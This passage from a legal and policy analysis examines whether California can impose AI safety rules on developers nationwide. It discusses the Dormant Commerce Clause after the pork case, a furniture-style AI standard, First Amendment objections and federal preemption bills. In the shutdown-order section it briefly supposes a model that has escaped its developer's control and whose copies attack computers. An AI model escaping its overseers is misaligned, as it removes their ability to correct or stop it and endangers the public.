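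California has limited leverage over AI developers through their headquarters, because some, such as Microsoft and Amazon, are based in Washington state, and others could move. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, after Newsom signed a law on schools and transgender pupils that Musk opposed. An AI developer would find it harder to move its researchers than its registered address, since many of them could easily get jobs at nearby competitors. An expensive enough rule could still make the move worthwhile.

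California therefore faces a trade-off that did not arise with TB 117. A rule on sales would give companies no reason to leave the state, but it wouldn't cover the models they use internally. California could reach those models by regulating what companies do inside the state, but that might drive them out. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its duties are light and don't depend on where a company is based. If California limited how companies use their own models, as its agencies proposed in November 2026 for self-improving AI, developers would have a much stronger reason to move or to challenge the state's authority.

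## Court decisions and federal bills: whether one state may set the rule

A developer that objects to a California rule can challenge it in court or ask Congress to override it. Furniture makers sued and lost in 1977, and Congress never overrode the flame test while it was in force. AI developers may do better in Congress, where several proposals would displace state laws. Winning in court is harder than it used to be, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California sales rule that affected farms across the country.

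### Three constitutional limits

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this power also limits what states can do, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the Dormant Commerce Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes three kinds of argument that challengers have used against state laws.

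The most straightforward ground for challenging a state law is discrimination. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and courts generally strike down a law that clearly does so. For example, a California law that required safety tests only from developers based elsewhere would almost certainly fail. A state can save a discriminatory law only by proving that it serves a legitimate local purpose that no neutral rule could serve.

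Challengers have also argued that a state law is invalid if it controls business done wholly outside the state. The Supreme Court struck down some laws partly for this reason, but never gave a general rule for when such control makes a law invalid.

Courts may strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if it burdens trade too heavily. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), known as Pike balancing, they uphold such a law unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

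### What the pork case decided

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned Proposition 12, California's ban on selling whole pork from tightly confined pigs. The producers conceded that the law put the same burdens on farms inside and outside California, so they could not argue that it discriminated against out-of-state farms. They argued instead that it controlled farming in other states and that its costs outweighed its benefits to Californians.

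All nine justices rejected a rule that would almost automatically strike down state laws that control business in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behaviour in other states. He read the older cases as being about deliberate discrimination, such as laws that stopped companies in other states from competing on price.

The justices split over Pike balancing, which weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. For the pork producers' case to proceed, the same five justices had to agree both that courts could weigh the burdens and benefits at issue and that the producers had adequately alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

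| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can judges weigh such a burden against benefits like these? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |

Each question had a majority for yes, but only four justices answered yes to both. The producers therefore lost by five votes to four.

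Gorsuch's reasons for finding no substantial burden matter most for AI. He wrote that meat companies could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. These match the three choices in the cost model, which are one version, two versions or withdrawal. In his view, a law does not burden interstate commerce merely because it makes a company's preferred way of operating more expensive. He relied on a 1978 case in which the Court let Maryland bar oil producers from running petrol stations.

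Only three other justices joined that part of the opinion. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue that lower courts must still follow it, because it is the narrowest ground on which the producers lost (Goldsmith and Volokh, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*). The Congressional Research Service reads the case somewhat differently and expects courts to require an allegation of discrimination before they do any balancing. Both readings make a challenge harder. But five justices thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, so a company with stronger facts might still succeed.

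### Why a condition of sale is safer

Gorsuch wrote for a majority that the Pike cases leave a state free to regulate ordinary consumer goods sold inside its borders, if it treats all sellers alike. TB 117 was such a rule because it covered only furniture for use in California.

An AI rule could take the same form. California could bar anyone from offering a frontier model to users in the state unless the model passes a test. A Nevada company could still train a model that fails the test and sell it outside California. But if California barred anyone from *training* a model without certain precautions, the rule would cover a training run in Nevada for customers in Texas. *Ross* did not uphold a law of that kind, which would come much closer to regulating business wholly outside the state.

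A product safety standard may even be easier to defend in court than Proposition 12 was, because it concerns the product itself. Pork from a farm that meets California's standard can be identical to pork from a farm that doesn't. But a sofa that fails a flame test, or an AI model that helps with a biological weapon, differs from one that meets the standard in a way that could matter to the person using it.

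California has more freedom to regulate development that happens within its borders. On 15 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case concerns how OpenAI develops models rather than whether a model met a condition of sale. Because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, the state should find it easier to show a local connection. It would lack that connection with a developer that worked entirely in Nevada and had no Californian customers.

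### A furniture-style standard for AI

Under the imaginary rule, a model may give usable help on fewer than five of 500 requests about biological weapons. A claim that the rule discriminates against out-of-state companies would probably fail, because it would apply to every developer and several of the largest are Californian. After *Ross*, effects in other states would not be enough to defeat the rule either.

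The burden would depend on how cheaply the company could make a separate version for California, and it would be small if a filter for Californian users were enough. Goldsmith and Volokh argue that courts should consider how well online companies can now locate their users, which companies already do for advertising, fraud detection and legal compliance. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because the court assumed that a website could not keep New Yorkers out. That assumption is no longer realistic for an ordinary chatbot.

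Goldsmith and Volokh's argument comes with the condition that the law should give a company a defence if it made reasonable efforts to keep the forbidden material out of the state. A California AI standard would be easier to defend if it excused a developer whose user had disguised their location.

A company that could pass only by changing its main training run would have a stronger case. It could argue that a separate model for California was too expensive and the state's market too large to abandon, so California was deciding what everyone else could buy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar point about pork, writing that producers had little choice but to comply because of California's market share. Gorsuch would answer that the company could still leave the California market. The rules most likely to become national in practice are therefore also the most exposed to this challenge.

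Open-weight models are the hardest case. The assumption behind the 1997 decision still largely holds for them, and Californians could download a model even after its developer left the California market.

If a court did weigh costs against benefits, it might also ask whether the test worked. A furniture maker in the 1990s could have pointed to the federal finding that foam treated to pass TB 117 burned much like untreated foam. An AI developer could make a similar argument if scores on California's test did not predict how models behave in use. But judges who agree with Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would leave the weighing of costs and benefits to legislators.

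### Disclosure duties and shutdown orders

Disclosure duties like those in California's SB 53 burden commerce much less, because writing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, and most large developers already had one.

SB 53 is most vulnerable under the Commerce Clause because its duties do not depend on where training takes place. Read literally, they cover a developer that trains in Nevada and serves nobody in California. A court could refuse to apply the law to that developer without striking down the rest. New York reduced this risk by covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

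Differences between state laws are unlikely to be enough for a successful challenge. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Laws would conflict if one state required a model to refuse a request that another required it to answer, but a developer that can locate its users could often obey both. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices did not say how courts should treat conflicting state requirements. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that a separate test for inconsistent laws survives *Ross*.

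A shutdown order, which California's agencies proposed in November 2026, would be harder to defend if it extended beyond the state. Ordering a company to stop serving Californians is much like banning the sale of a sofa in California, but ordering it to switch off every copy of a model would also end the service for someone in Ohio whose requests go to a server in Nevada.

California would have its best argument for a wider order if the model had escaped its developer's control, because copies in other states could then attack computers in California. The state could also direct the order at staff in San Francisco, but stopping their work would still affect customers elsewhere.

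On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sought a broader restriction, suing five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). The request does not rest on a state standard, but a judge who granted it would still have to decide how far the order should extend beyond the people who brought the case.

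### The free-speech objection

Disclosure laws are safer under the Commerce Clause, but companies can object that the state is forcing them to speak. The First Amendment protects people and companies from some compelled speech as well as censorship.

Courts give states more room to make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells than to make it give opinions on a disputed subject. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to rules requiring "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

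xAI has raised a speech objection to another California law, which requires developers to disclose what they used to train their models. A trial court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California responded that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal was pending in July 2026.

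Even a win for California there would not fully protect SB 53. A summary of training data is mostly factual, but a framework includes the company's judgement of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. That judgement looks more like the opinions in the social media case. In the state's favour, developers choose what risk thresholds and tests to describe, and many published similar documents before they had to. The ban on materially false statements is probably the easiest part to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to commercial deception.

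An AI standard modeled on the furniture rule could also raise a free-speech objection that the foam standard never did. A developer could argue that limiting what a model may answer restricts speech because of its content. xAI used this argument in July 2026 against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, and xAI appealed the same day.

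The state's interest in restricting instructions for making a biological weapon would be far stronger than its interest in most speech cases. The free-speech objection would carry more weight against a broad standard that also led models to refuse ordinary questions about biology.

### The executive order and the task force

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Some Republicans had already tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI rules to bills that Congress had to pass, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

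An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank critical of the order, notes that the order does not automatically preempt any state law. The order could direct federal agencies to look for legal grounds to challenge state laws, and it suggested that some of those laws might interfere with interstate commerce.

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state laws in court. The memo creating it, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the president's complaint that state regulation creates a patchwork of 50 different regimes.

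xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being.

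The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated constitutional equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not rest its case on interstate commerce. The equal protection argument has little bearing on a frontier safety law, which doesn't deal with race or sex. Colorado had already repealed its law by July, when a new federal proposal singled out that law for criticism (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

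In Minnesota, the department supported xAI in August by filing a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views without becoming a party (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The September ruling left the Minnesota law in force. The administration therefore has no decision on the merits from either case that it could use against California.

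In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

Political pressure may be more effective than lawsuits in some states. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia still went on to unseat a sitting senator. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

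### What Congress might displace

Congress has much more power over state AI laws than the president does. It can preempt them, as it did with state fire rules for furniture. If it does, the Dormant Commerce Clause matters much less.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on its use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

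Much of the federal draft resembles SB 53. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, and it defines catastrophic risk by the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules. Passing the draft would be de jure spread, because Congress would make a version of California's requirements binding nationwide and stop states from adding to them.

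The line between development and deployment would matter a great deal for a California product standard. A rule that companies could meet with a filter would probably survive, but they could apply the filter only in California. A rule aimed at the main training run would be more likely to change the model for everyone, but the draft would block it. A condition of sale that a developer could meet only by changing its training would fall between the two. California would say that this condition regulates deployment, and the developer would say that in practice it regulates development.

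Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft takes the current floor for state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling". A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further. The draft's expiry date, which the furniture act of 2020 lacks, weakens this objection, since states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress acted again. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state could not respond to a new danger from training during that period.

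Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes no promise to leave stricter state rules in place. The sponsors' summary lists avoiding a patchwork of state regulation among the bill's aims.

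A Senate plan reported in September went further on safety. Aides told Reuters that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed over who would run the safety tests (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

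A power to block releases is closer to TB 117 than anything in current state law, because it could keep an unsafe product off the market. If a federal rule created that power, it would no longer matter whether companies chose to follow California.

House plans from November 2026 would instead keep stricter state laws in place. The federal rule would then be a minimum, and California could still set a stricter standard that companies might follow nationwide.

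#### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced. Two of the three senators who led the September talks will have less power, because Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the committee that handles AI.

The result makes it less likely that Congress will block state laws without putting much in their place. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. He could veto a bill that let California go further, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. If the two sides cannot agree on a bill, the state laws stay in force.

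### State laws that accept federal rules

California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal standard by writing equivalence clauses into their laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first decides whether a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least roughly as strict as the state requirement. If the agency approves it, a developer can file a declaration choosing to follow the federal version. Complying with that version then satisfies the matching state duty, and violating it also violates state law.

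The clauses in California and New York accept federal substitutes only for reporting critical safety incidents, while the one in Illinois also accepts them for the state's framework and independent audit requirements. So a developer in California would still have to publish a framework under state law even if it followed a stricter federal one.

Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make implied preemption less likely. Implied preemption occurs when a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law even though Congress did not expressly displace it. A company has less basis for claiming a conflict if the state already accepts compliance with equivalent federal requirements. The clauses would not protect the state requirements if Congress expressly barred them, as the June draft would.

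Congress took almost the opposite approach with furniture, making California's cigarette test federal law and barring most other state fire rules. Under the AI clauses, the federal government would write its own rule and state officials would decide whether it was good enough. States would have more room to reject a weak federal standard, but companies would have less certainty, since agencies in three states could reach three different answers.

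### Rules that other states' voters did not choose

When a company follows California's rule nationwide, people in Ohio live with its effects, as they did with sofas treated with flame retardants, but they cannot vote for or against the legislators who wrote it.

The same worry was part of Kavanaugh's objection to Proposition 12. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*, he pointed out that Californians buy a large share of the country's pork but produce very little. Californian voters could therefore require changes on farms whose owners had no vote in the state. This part of the argument is weaker for AI, because many of the main developers, their staff and their investors are in California, although users elsewhere are still unrepresented.

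Defenders of state rules can answer that no state imposed anything on Ohio, because companies chose to sell one version since it was cheaper. That is legally correct, and Gorsuch relied on similar reasoning. It is a less satisfying answer for someone in Ohio, since the company made the choice and the customer may have had no alternative. But Ohio does have some power of its own. It could have banned treated foam, which would have forced makers to either split production or give up one of the two markets.

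Congress can also override a state rule, and people in Ohio vote for its members. This was a weak safeguard for furniture because Congress acted only after California had dropped the flame test. AI has attracted far more attention in Washington, with several competing proposals in 2026 alone, but none of those described here had become law by early December.

The best reply is that leaving AI unregulated also affects people who had no say. If a model developed in San Francisco helps someone start an epidemic, the disease will spread beyond California, and Ohioans elected neither the developer's managers nor California's legislators. Carson called state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress stalls, which is a fair description for this kind of danger. The reply is much less persuasive for a rule that mainly protects the person using the product. An adult in Ohio might reasonably want a chatbot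 that California considers too frank, just as some people would have preferred an untreated sofa.

Other large states can use the same power. Supreme Court justices asked how Proposition 12 differed from a ban on goods made under labour conditions that a state disliked. Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) concludes that *Ross* did not settle that question. Goldsmith and Volokh apply *Ross*'s reasoning to state laws against viewpoint discrimination by online platforms. Texas might try a similar rule for chatbots, subject to the First Amendment, and developers might find it cheapest to apply that rule in California too. Californians who defend their state's influence because companies are free to choose would have to accept the same argument from Texas.
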